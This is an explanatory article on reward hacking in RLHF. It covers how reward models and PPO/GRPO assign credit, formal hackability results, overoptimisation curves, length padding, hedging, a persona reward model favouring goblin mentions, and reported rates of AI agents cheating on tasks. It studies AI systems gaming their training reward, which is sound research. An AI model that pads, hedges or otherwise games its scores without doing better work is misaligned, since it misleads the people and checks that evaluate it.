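# Reward hacking in RLHF and the size of the units that are scored

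## What is scored in RLHF, and what counts as reward hacking?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of the text it produces. People compare answers, a second model learns to score answers by predicting which ones people will prefer, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT in 2022, and most chat assistants since then have been trained with some version of it.

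In RLHF, a score usually applies to a whole response, but it can also apply to a passage, a sentence, a reasoning step, or a single token (the word or word fragment that a language model produces at each step). For an AI agent, it can apply to a long series of actions. The stretch that receives one score is the scored unit. Granularity means how small these units are, so finer granularity gives more scores per response. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, including behavior that doesn't improve the work. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing better work, and the opportunities for this depend on which units are scored.

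### From judgements to a trained policy

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible next token a probability based on the text so far. By the time RLHF begins, the policy has already learned from a very large body of text and from example answers that people wrote. But example answers are expensive, and for qualities like tone or harmlessness there is seldom one correct answer to copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write the ideal one.

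The raw data in RLHF are comparisons. A rater sees a prompt $x$ and two responses, and picks a winner $y_w$ over a loser $y_l$. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions can change and suggested checking the latest sources. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which was more accurate, longer and more cautious. The label is a single bit, so it does not show which of these qualities led to the choice.

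The next stage fits a reward model, which gives a score $r(x,y)$ to a response, to a large pile of such labels. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and makes the chance of a win depend only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

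$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

The loss depends only on the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the loss, so a score of 7 is meaningful only relative to another response's score.

Developers usually build the reward model from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next token, with a small head that outputs one number. The head's input is often the network's internal state at the token that marks the end of the response. The scored unit in the standard pipeline is therefore the whole response. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't require this, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ could instead be two candidate sentences.

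Finally, the training algorithm improves the policy $\pi$ against the reward model, with a charge for drifting away from the model it started from, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The term with $r$ is the average score of the policy's responses. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are (zero when they are identical), and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty for drift. Developers add the penalty because the reward model is an estimate trained on a limited set of comparisons, and its scores can be high and badly wrong on text unlike anything in that set. Liu and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the policy may exploit weaknesses of the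 reward model instead of improving.

Some training methods replace the reward model with a rule that gives a verifiable reward, such as checking whether the output matches a known answer or passes a test. Others replace the human raters with an AI. The optimisation stage looks much the same in both cases.

### One score, many decisions

Take a question with a short answer: how many days is it from 28 February to 3 March 2028? Suppose the policy writes this.

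> 2028 is a leap year, so February has 29 days. One day takes you to 29 February, and three more take you to 3 March. The answer is 4 days.
>
> Leap years come every four years, without exception.

The answer is right. The last sentence is wrong (1900 was not a leap year).

The policy produced this text in about 45 separate choices, one per token, and the reward model returns one number for the lot. Many RLHF methods simplify the problem away: they treat the prompt as the situation and the whole response as a single action, a set-up that goes by the name of contextual bandit. But the update still has to change the probabilities of individual tokens, so at some point the one number has to become a number for each of them. Seen token by token, the reward is zero all the way through the response and then arrives in full at the last token. The drift penalty is easier to spread out, because the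 log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Common implementations therefore charge the penalty at every token and pay out the score at the end.

Credit assignment means deciding how strongly to reinforce or discourage each part of the response. The advantage determines this by measuring how much better or worse than expected the outcome was after a given choice. Training makes a choice more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

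Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the usual algorithm for RLHF, trains an extra network, the value model, to predict the final score from any point in the response. In its simplest form, leaving the drift penalty aside, the advantage of the token at position $t$ is

$$A_t = r(x,y) - V(x,y_{<t})$$

where $V$ is the value model's prediction just before that token. Say the leap-year answer scores 0.8. If the prediction at the start was 0.5, the opening token gets +0.3. If the prediction had climbed to 0.9 by the end of the calculation, the token that opens the false sentence gets −0.1. So PPO can extract different credit for different tokens from a single score, but only as well as its value model predicts. It also caps each update: once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion from its old value (20% is a common setting), the algorithm gains nothing by pushing it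 further the same way.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the value model. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of response $i$ is its score relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in the response gets the same $A_i$. Suppose a rule checks only whether the final answer is "4 days", and two of four responses pass. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The leap-year answer passes, so each of its tokens gets +1, including those that state the false claim.

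### The same answer at every size

A designer can score the false sentence and the correct sum differently by splitting the answer into smaller units. The table shows the units of the leap-year answer at each size.

| Scored unit | What receives a score in the example | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Token | "4", "days", "without", "exception" and every other token | about 45 |
| Reasoning step | each move in the calculation, such as "three more take you to 3 March" | about 4 |
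| Sentence | "Leap years come every four years, without exception." and each of the others | 4 |
| Passage | the calculation; the remark about leap years | 2 |
| Response | the whole answer | 1 |
| Multi-turn trajectory | the answer, the user's next question and the reply to it, taken together | 1 |

Sentences and steps do not always match. The second sentence contains two steps of the calculation, and the last contains none. A rule or model called the segmenter sets where each unit begins and ends, and two reasonable segmenters can divide the same answer differently.

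Scoring smaller units does not always make a mistake easier to locate. A score for the last sentence isolates the mistake, but scores for its tokens do not obviously do so, since "every", "four" and "years" are all harmless until "without exception" makes a decent rule of thumb false. If the user then asks whether 1900 was a leap year and the policy says yes, a score for the whole exchange can take into account that the mistake has misled someone. An agent's trajectory can include hundreds of commands and file edits, with a single check at the end.

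### Judged, scored, credited

"Token-level reward" can mean several things, because designers choose separately which unit the rater judges, which the reward model scores and which the training algorithm credits. In standard RLHF, the rater compares two whole responses, the reward model scores one whole response, and PPO credits individual tokens. One could accurately call this token-level training, even though no person or model assessed individual tokens.

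A developer can also train a reward model on comparisons of whole responses and still have it output a number for every token, with the numbers adding up to the response's score. The scored unit is then the token, but the judged unit is still the response, and no rater has checked whether any particular token deserves its number. Alternatively, raters can mark each reasoning step, and a process reward model (a reward model that scores steps) can learn from their marks. If the training algorithm takes the lowest step score as the reward for the whole response, GRPO then gives every token the same credit, even though the raters judged individual steps.

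Changing the credited, scored or judged unit affects hacking in different ways. Changing only the credited unit leaves the policy's objective the same, but affects how quickly and reliably training finds high-scoring text, including hacks. Changing the scored unit introduces new scores, and what the policy maximises then depends on the rule for combining them, such as a sum or a minimum. Changing the judged unit affects what raters can notice, and therefore what the reward model learns.

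### When a reward is hackable

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Rogero, 2026), retells OpenAI's account of a case of reward hacking it ran into in 2026. OpenAI had built a reward model to bring out a "Nerdy" persona, but the model unintentionally scored outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures higher than comparable outputs that did not. Policies trained against it learned to mention creatures. Their outputs then went into the fine-tuning data for new models, which picked up the habit too.

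Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They consider two reward functions, a true one that measures what people want and a proxy that training maximises. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

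$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A pair of rewards is hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other, and unhackable otherwise. In everyday usage, reward hacking also includes behaviour that raises the measured reward while quality stays flat.

Their toy example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each clean room is truly worth 1, a proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom but none for the kitchen is incomplete but safe, because any gain in proxy score adds at least one room's worth of true value, while neglecting the kitchen loses at most one. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, since a robot that cleans only the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards every room can also be hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen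 are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3 and the proxy gives 1 point for each, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) than for cleaning the kitchen alone (truly worth 3). A reward that gives one point per correct sentence has the same problem when one sentence carries most of the value.

A proxy that is safe when a robot either cleans a room or does not can become unsafe when choices are probabilistic, as a language model's are. In the earlier example, every room is truly worth 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom. A robot that always cleans the attic and no other room averages 1 under both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, averages 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, although the second has the higher true reward.

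Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that choose actions by probability), a proxy reward and the true reward can be unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value, which makes it useless for choosing between policies, or if the two rank all policies identically.

The reasoning is easiest to follow if a policy may toss a weighted coin at the start to decide which of two policies to follow throughout. Suppose two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, and neither reward is constant. Then some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both, and a weighted coin toss between them can yield any average reward in between. Suppose another policy does as well as a mixture with a 60% chance of the best policy under the true reward, but as well as a 70% mixture under the proxy. A 65% mixture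 would then score higher than that policy under the true reward and lower under the proxy, which contradicts the assumption. So the two percentages must match for every policy, which means that both rewards rank all policies in the same order. The proof for policies that choose afresh at each step takes more work but reaches the same conclusion.

No choice of scored unit gives a general guarantee against reward hacking. Token scores, sentence scores and response scores all produce an average total that ranks policies, and unless that ranking is exactly right or rates all policies equally, it puts some pair of policies in the wrong order. The theorem covers finite decision problems in which the reward depends only on the current state and action, and text generation with a length limit fits that description if the state is everything written so far. The drift penalty does not restore the guarantee,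 because the theorem holds for any set of policies with some "volume", and the policies near the starting model form such a set. The penalty can limit how far training moves, and therefore how much damage a bad ranking does.

However, Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they concede that their definition is arguably too strict because it counts pairs of policies that training would hardly ever reach. They also show that for any finite list of policies that differ in behaviour, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a perfect ranking. The scored unit can change which mistakes the ranking contains and how easily training leads to them, but experiments are needed to measure these effects.

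Reward hacking is common in some models of late 2026 and rare in others. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests from an AI security company, AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% with Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the worst of the 20 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8% of runs, and notes that the confidence intervals are wide. These rates are for agents working on tasks and do not carry over to a chat model's answers.

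## How does a policy exploit one score for a whole response?

A chat model's answer usually gets a single score that covers accuracy, completeness, clarity, tone and layout, so a response can do badly on one of these and make up for it on another. Imagine a crude reward model that gives 2 points for a correct answer and 1 point for every 100 tokens. A correct answer of 100 tokens scores 3. A wrong answer of 350 tokens scores 3.5, and by the Bradley-Terry formula it has a 62% chance of beating the correct one. A reward model can learn something like this rule from labels that mix these qualities together, like the one on the two answers about the South African president.

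Padding a response is also an easier way to raise the score than getting more answers right. Any language model can write another 250 tokens, but getting more answers right may take knowledge that the policy doesn't have. Padding therefore appears in the policy's responses far more often than new knowledge does, so training has more of it to reinforce.

A single score also doesn't show which part of the response earned it, which is why GRPO reinforced the false sentence in the leap-year answer. Over many responses these accidents mostly cancel out, since a sentence with no effect on the score appears in low-scoring responses too, but training doesn't discourage the false sentence either. The same ambiguity does more lasting damage earlier, when the reward model learns from one bit per pair of responses. Any feature that often appears in the preferred response can come to raise the reward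 model's score, whether or not the raters cared about it.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as a policy is optimised further against a reward model. Collecting human judgements of every policy at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies from the GPT-3 family against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

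They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-$n$, which involves no training of the policy: it writes $n$ responses and the one with the highest proxy score wins. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Two formulas fit the gold curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

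Here $R$ is the gain in gold score and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which differ between the two methods, set how fast the gold score first rises and how strongly it then turns down. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$. For RL, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

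Neither noisy labels nor ordinary random error in the proxy can explain the downturn. The labels had no noise, because the gold model always marked its own higher-scoring response as the winner. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread, then the gold score rises on average by half as much as the proxy score and never falls. For it to fall, the errors must follow some other distribution, or the proxy must be systematically wrong about the kind of text that heavy optimisation produces.

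Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The drift penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy, so it worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

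Later work found the same hump in training without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, with this loss for each pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\tau \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

This is the reward-model loss with a log-ratio of probabilities in place of $r$. The policy acts as its own reward model, and each pair of whole responses still has one label. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the policies drifted,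 and Gao's formula for RL fit the curves. With loose limits on drift, the best results often came a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

The early curves left the role of data unclear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a ceiling on the gain $\Delta$ in gold score from $M$ comparisons and a drift budget of $K$:

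$$\Delta \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $s$ is the spread of gold scores and $p$ is the fraction of all possible responses that could answer a given prompt. The reasoning treats optimisation as picking a winner from a pile. The best of $N$ draws from a bell curve lies about $s\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, so the data can identify the best of that many and no more. Best-of-$N$ costs roughly $\log N$ in drift, which gives the other limit.

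To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for a curve in $\log M$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Adding data therefore helps slowly, since $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only about 40% over that 500-fold increase. They only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, so it is still unknown whether the law holds when the policy is trained.

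### Length, the best-documented exploit

Gao's curves show that quality falls, but they don't show how the policy raises its score. Researchers have looked hardest at length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences: human ratings of answers to open questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and synthetic preferences over dialogue (RLCD). They sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after PPO within each bin, which separates gains that come from moving to longer answers from other gains.

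| Dataset | Average tokens, before → after PPO | Reward gain left at equal length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, 98% of the gain came from longer answers. Stack looks better partly because its answers were already close to the length limit and could not get much longer.

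The last column comes from a second experiment, in which Singhal and colleagues threw the reward model away and scored each response by how close it came to a target length $L$:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Policies rewarded only for length beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on a learned reward. The judge, a panel of prompted OpenAI models, may well favour long answers, but that doesn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty steered the policy towards more descriptive text, because repetition would have taken it further from the starting model. Without the penalty, the win rate dropped to 53%.

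A longer answer can be better if the extra text informs the reader, but the reward models had learned little besides length. On WebGPT, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Balancing the training data, so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, removed the correlation but cut the model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, when guessing would give 50%. On RLCD, the same balancing barely changed the correlation. Penalising length, discarding long outputs and strengthening the drift penalty were also tried, but none had a setting that worked on every dataset.

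Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to separate length from quality inside the reward model. Their model has two output heads, a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$. The sum of the two must predict the raters' choices, and an extra loss pulls the heads apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = \left|\rho(r_Q, \ell)\right| - \rho(r_L, \ell)$$

where $\ell$ is the number of tokens and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch. Minimising it pushes the length head's correlation towards 1 and the quality head's towards 0. A further term keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles. When RL begins, the length head goes in the bin and the policy trains on $r_Q$ alone.

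The quality head's rank correlation with length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight students compared policies with similar average response lengths and preferred the ones trained with the quality head. Some length bias remained. On test pairs where raters had chosen the shorter response, the ordinary reward model scored that response higher 39.3% of the time and the quality head 45.4%, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

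In a later paper, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got much worse results with ODIN. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO under several remedies and used the model DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. After one pass through the data, the policy trained with ODIN's quality head won none of its comparisons on the benchmark AlpacaEval, and its average response length was 3,672, up from 899 for the starting model. Plain PPO reached an average length of 2,008 and won 0.4%. However, the best checkpoint from the ODIN run had a length-adjusted win rate of 69%, similar to the best checkpoint from every other method. Both results can be right, because Chen and colleagues compared the best policies they could find at each length. Separating out length can produce a good policy that then gets worse as training continues.

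Length was also a poor warning sign in those runs, since the most successful policy wrote answers a third longer than the starting model's and won 75% of comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues had already found that adding a length penalty to DPO did not remove the hump. In their experiments, length accounted for more of the learned reward in small models and under tight drift limits, so a policy under a tighter limit can rely more on the easiest feature.

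### Limiting the payoff and filtering the features

The winning method in the comparison by Fu and colleagues was their own, Preference As Reward. It leaves the reward model alone and changes how much a high score is worth. With one reference response to the same prompt, written by the starting model, the reward is

$$r_{\mathrm{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between a new response's score and a reference response's score into the chance that the new response beats the reference. Fu and colleagues use this chance as the reward. A response 2 points above the reference gets 0.88 and one 6 points above gets 0.998, so raising the gap to 10 points adds almost nothing. They chose a reward that levels off because several of their runs began to degrade once the proxy score passed about 6. Large rewards also make the value model harder to train, which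 destabilises PPO.

The transformation never changes which of two responses scores higher, so if the reward model ranks a padded answer above a concise one, it still does so afterwards. This is consistent with the results, in which the method held its win rate through two passes over the data but its best checkpoint was no better than plain PPO's. Developers gain a longer period in which it's safe to stop training. Fu and colleagues expect hacking in any sufficiently long run, but they saw none in their GRPO runs, which have no value model to destabilise, so some of the benefit may be specific to PPO.

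*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) modifies the reward model instead. Its method, InfoRM, compresses each response into an internal representation before scoring it. Training maximises the information this representation carries about the raters' choice and minimises the information it carries about the text, so features that don't help predict the choice should drop out. Unlike ODIN, InfoRM doesn't require a developer to name the offending feature in advance.

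If raters really do choose longer answers more often, length helps predict their choices, so the filter isn't trained to remove it. But the compressed representation can also help detect and limit hacking. Across four language models and 15 datasets, Miao and colleagues found that responses GPT-4 identified as hacked lay far from the starting model's responses in that space. They penalise this distance during RL in place of the usual drift penalty on token probabilities, which leaves the policy freer to change its wording. Developers can also use the share of outliers as a warning to stop training.

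### Different scores for equally good answers

A reward model can give exploitable rewards even when it always ranks good answers above bad ones. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had reward models score answers to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several right answers because there were singles and doubles champions. Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, gave these scores to four of the champions: Novak Djokovic −1.3, Barbora Strýcová −1.7, Hsieh Su-wei −8.2 and Juan Sebastián Cabal −15.4. Robert Farah, who won the doubles with Cabal, got −19.3, slightly below a player who hadn't won.

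GRPO computes advantages from such gaps. If a group consisted of the first four answers, their advantages would be about +0.93, +0.86, −0.27 and −1.52, and training would teach the policy to stop naming Cabal. Shrinking the gaps a hundredfold would leave the advantages the same, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

Viswanathan and colleagues call this oversensitivity and measure it separately from the ability to tell good from bad. Write $u$ for a response's true usefulness, which comes in whole-number levels, and suppose the reward is

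$$r(y) = s\,u(y) + c + \eta(y), \qquad |\eta(y)| < s/2$$

where $s$ is the reward for one more level of usefulness, $c$ is a constant and $\eta$ collects everything irrelevant, such as style. Since $\eta$ can't bridge the gap between levels, a better response always scores higher, and the reward model gets full marks on a benchmark of good-versus-bad pairs. Within a level, though, $\eta$ is the only thing that varies. If it follows a pattern that is easier to learn than the task, the policy learns the pattern.

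Researchers deliberately set up a case where a policy could exploit a single score for a whole response. In 80% of the comparisons used to train a reward model, one response followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the remaining 20%, both were equally correct, but one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". Policies trained with this reward model first got better at following instructions, then got worse as they hedged more. One answer to a riddle read "I am a casino possibly a nightclub but likely a casino", and later in training "possibly" spread through the rest of the text.

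The proposed remedy makes the scores coarser. The reward model scores each response several times with a few of its internal connections randomly switched off, which shows how uncertain each score is. Responses whose scores probably lie within a set distance of each other form a group and get the same whole-number reward. In the hedging experiment, this reduced hedging and protected performance on the main task. Viswanathan and colleagues compared raw and grouped rewards 24 times, using four existing reward models on instruction-following and mathematics. Grouped rewards were better by more than one standard deviation in 10 comparisons and not significantly worse in any.

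All the RL runs used GRPO and started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On a test with several correct answers per question, grouping made a reward model called GRM better at treating equally good answers as equal (79% of the time, up from 41%) but worse at separating good answers from bad ones (83%, down from 97%). Grouping also cannot correct a large error. The set distance for Skywork V1 was 10 points, so Djokovic and Farah, 18 points apart, would still have ended up in different groups.

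### The case for scoring the whole response

A single score can capture qualities that belong only to the response as a whole. Suppose a user asks for three causes of a war and gets two, each well explained. Every sentence is good, so scoring sentences separately can't penalize the missing cause. A response can also recommend a drug in its first paragraph and warn against it in its last, though each paragraph reads well alone. Or it can be fluent and accurate but answer a slightly different question. A judge who sees the request and the full response can catch all three faults. Scoring the whole response also means the designer doesn't have to decide how much each part should count, a decision the designer got wrong by giving the cleaning robot one point per room.

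The meaning of a correct phrase can depend on what follows it. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a reward model whose score can be read at every point in a response. When the question was the capital of Italy, "Rome" got the highest final score. The score dropped when the response continued to "Rome, GA", a city in the American state of Georgia. With "Rome, also known as The Eternal City", it dipped and then partly recovered once the addition proved accurate. A score fixed after the first word would have rewarded the right answer and the wrong one equally. This one example doesn't show how often this matters, but the same thing happens whenever a later qualification, retraction or mistake changes what an earlier sentence means. A whole-response score is better in such cases only if the judge reads to the end and considers the parts together, which gets harder as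 responses grow.

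## What can raters judge reliably at each size?

Smaller units help only if someone can judge them. A reward model picks up the mistakes of the people or AI judge it learns from. Random mistakes do limited harm. If raters pick the wrong winner at random in one of five comparisons, a response that should win 88% of the time wins 73%. The reward model then learns a reward gap of about 1 instead of 2, but it still scores the better response higher. Mistakes that raters share do more harm. If most raters like quotations and can't tell which ones are invented, the reward model learns to score invented quotations highly, and the policy can generate any number of them.

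Annotation studies mostly measure agreement, meaning how often two raters give the same answer. Low agreement shows that a question is hard or vague, but high agreement is weaker evidence of quality, because two raters who overlook the same flaw still agree.

A developer can make judging easier by giving raters less text to judge, such as a sentence instead of a whole response, or by asking a narrower question, such as "do the sources support this?" instead of "which is better?" Many projects do both, which makes it hard to tell which change helped.

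### The study behind QA-Feedback

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, narrowed both. They had a small language model write paragraph-long answers to ambiguous factual questions, using passages from Wikipedia. Fifteen crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test then marked every stretch of the answers that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, or that stated a wrong or unverifiable fact. They also noted what was missing and rewrote each answer to fix the problems. Wu and colleagues later trained policies on the resulting dataset, QA-Feedback.

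Two workers marked each of 300 answers. They rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they usually agreed on whether a given piece of the answer contained one. Wu and colleagues therefore scored relevance by sub-sentence (cut at commas and semicolons), facts by sentence, and completeness over the whole answer.

| Question | Unit | Agreement | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
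| Is it irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent? | Sub-sentence | 83% | 0.66 |
| Does it contain a wrong or unverifiable fact? | Sentence | 92% | at most 0.82 |
| Is anything missing? | Whole answer | 85% | 0.60 |

Raw agreement overstates reliability when raters use one label much more often than the other. Workers found 75% of the answers incomplete, and two people who guessed "incomplete" that often would agree 63% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Wu and colleagues report only raw agreement, so the kappas here are rough estimates based on how often workers found each kind of fault across the dataset.

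Workers answered a different question at each size, so these figures don't show that a sentence is a better size than a sub-sentence or a whole answer. A worker can check a claim against the passages, but whether a remark is relevant depends on how much background the reader wants. The reward model for relevance had the same difficulty, and all 20 of its mistakes that Wu and colleagues examined concerned background information.

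Wu and colleagues report that workers also agreed more on each of these questions than on which of two answers was better, though they give no agreement figure for the comparisons. They attribute the difference to the questions' more concrete definitions. Their reward models' results fit this explanation, since the completeness model picked the better of two answers 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the overall preference model. But a formula, which is more consistent than a person, produced the completeness rankings from the workers' corrected answers.

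Marking errors and comparing answers each took about 6 minutes and cost $1.65 per question, while writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes. Marking errors cost more per answer, though, because raters marked only one answer in that time but made all six comparisons among four answers.

### Finding the edges of an error

Raters can find the same mistake and still mark different text. In the leap-year answer, one rater might mark "without exception" and another the whole eight-word sentence. The usual measure of overlap is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of one rater's marked text that the other also marked) and recall (the same share with the raters swapped). Counting by words, precision is 25% and recall is 100%, so F1 is only 0.4, even though both raters would have said yes if asked whether the sentence contained an error.

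Even experienced fields struggle to mark errors consistently. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compares several rounds of human error-marking on the same translations and reports that their overlap reached an F1 of at most 0.51. Four AI models scored between 0.39 and 0.44 against the human markings. The best models matched people on mistranslations and grammar, but every model scored zero on many rare errors, such as wrongly formatted currencies. People also agreed very little on the rare errors.

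*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges on translation errors, propaganda techniques and text generated from data. The models agreed only moderately with skilled human annotators, but they made mistakes about as often as skilled crowdworkers and cost a fraction as much per marking. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), no model agreed with human annotators as closely as two groups of humans agreed with each other.

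An AI judge with the same error rate as a crowd of human raters can still be easier to exploit. Different raters make different mistakes, and many of these cancel out over a large dataset. A single model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the policy can learn the pattern.

### Edits and critiques

A rater can also repair an error instead of marking it. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, proposed making the smallest edit that improves a rejected response. The original and the edited version form a new pair, and the changed tokens show where the improvement lies. Xu and colleagues define a response's reward as the average of its token rewards. If both versions have length $T$ and the unchanged tokens keep the same rewards, those tokens cancel out of the loss:

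$$\mathcal{L} \approx -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\in U} r_t^{\text{edited}} - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\in U} r_t^{\text{original}}\right)$$

where $U$ is the set of changed positions.

Claude 2 made all the edits in the experiment, so the results don't show how consistently people would edit. A reward model trained on the edited pairs picked the better response 85.2% of the time, compared with 58.2% for one trained on ordinary pairs. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising Claude's wording. With a single score for each response, training with the edited pairs raised the policy's win rate against a reference model from 46.5% to 51.2%. Scoring every token raised it to 51.6%, but that further increase is well within the margin of error. Nearly all the gain came from the edited pairs rather than from scoring smaller units.

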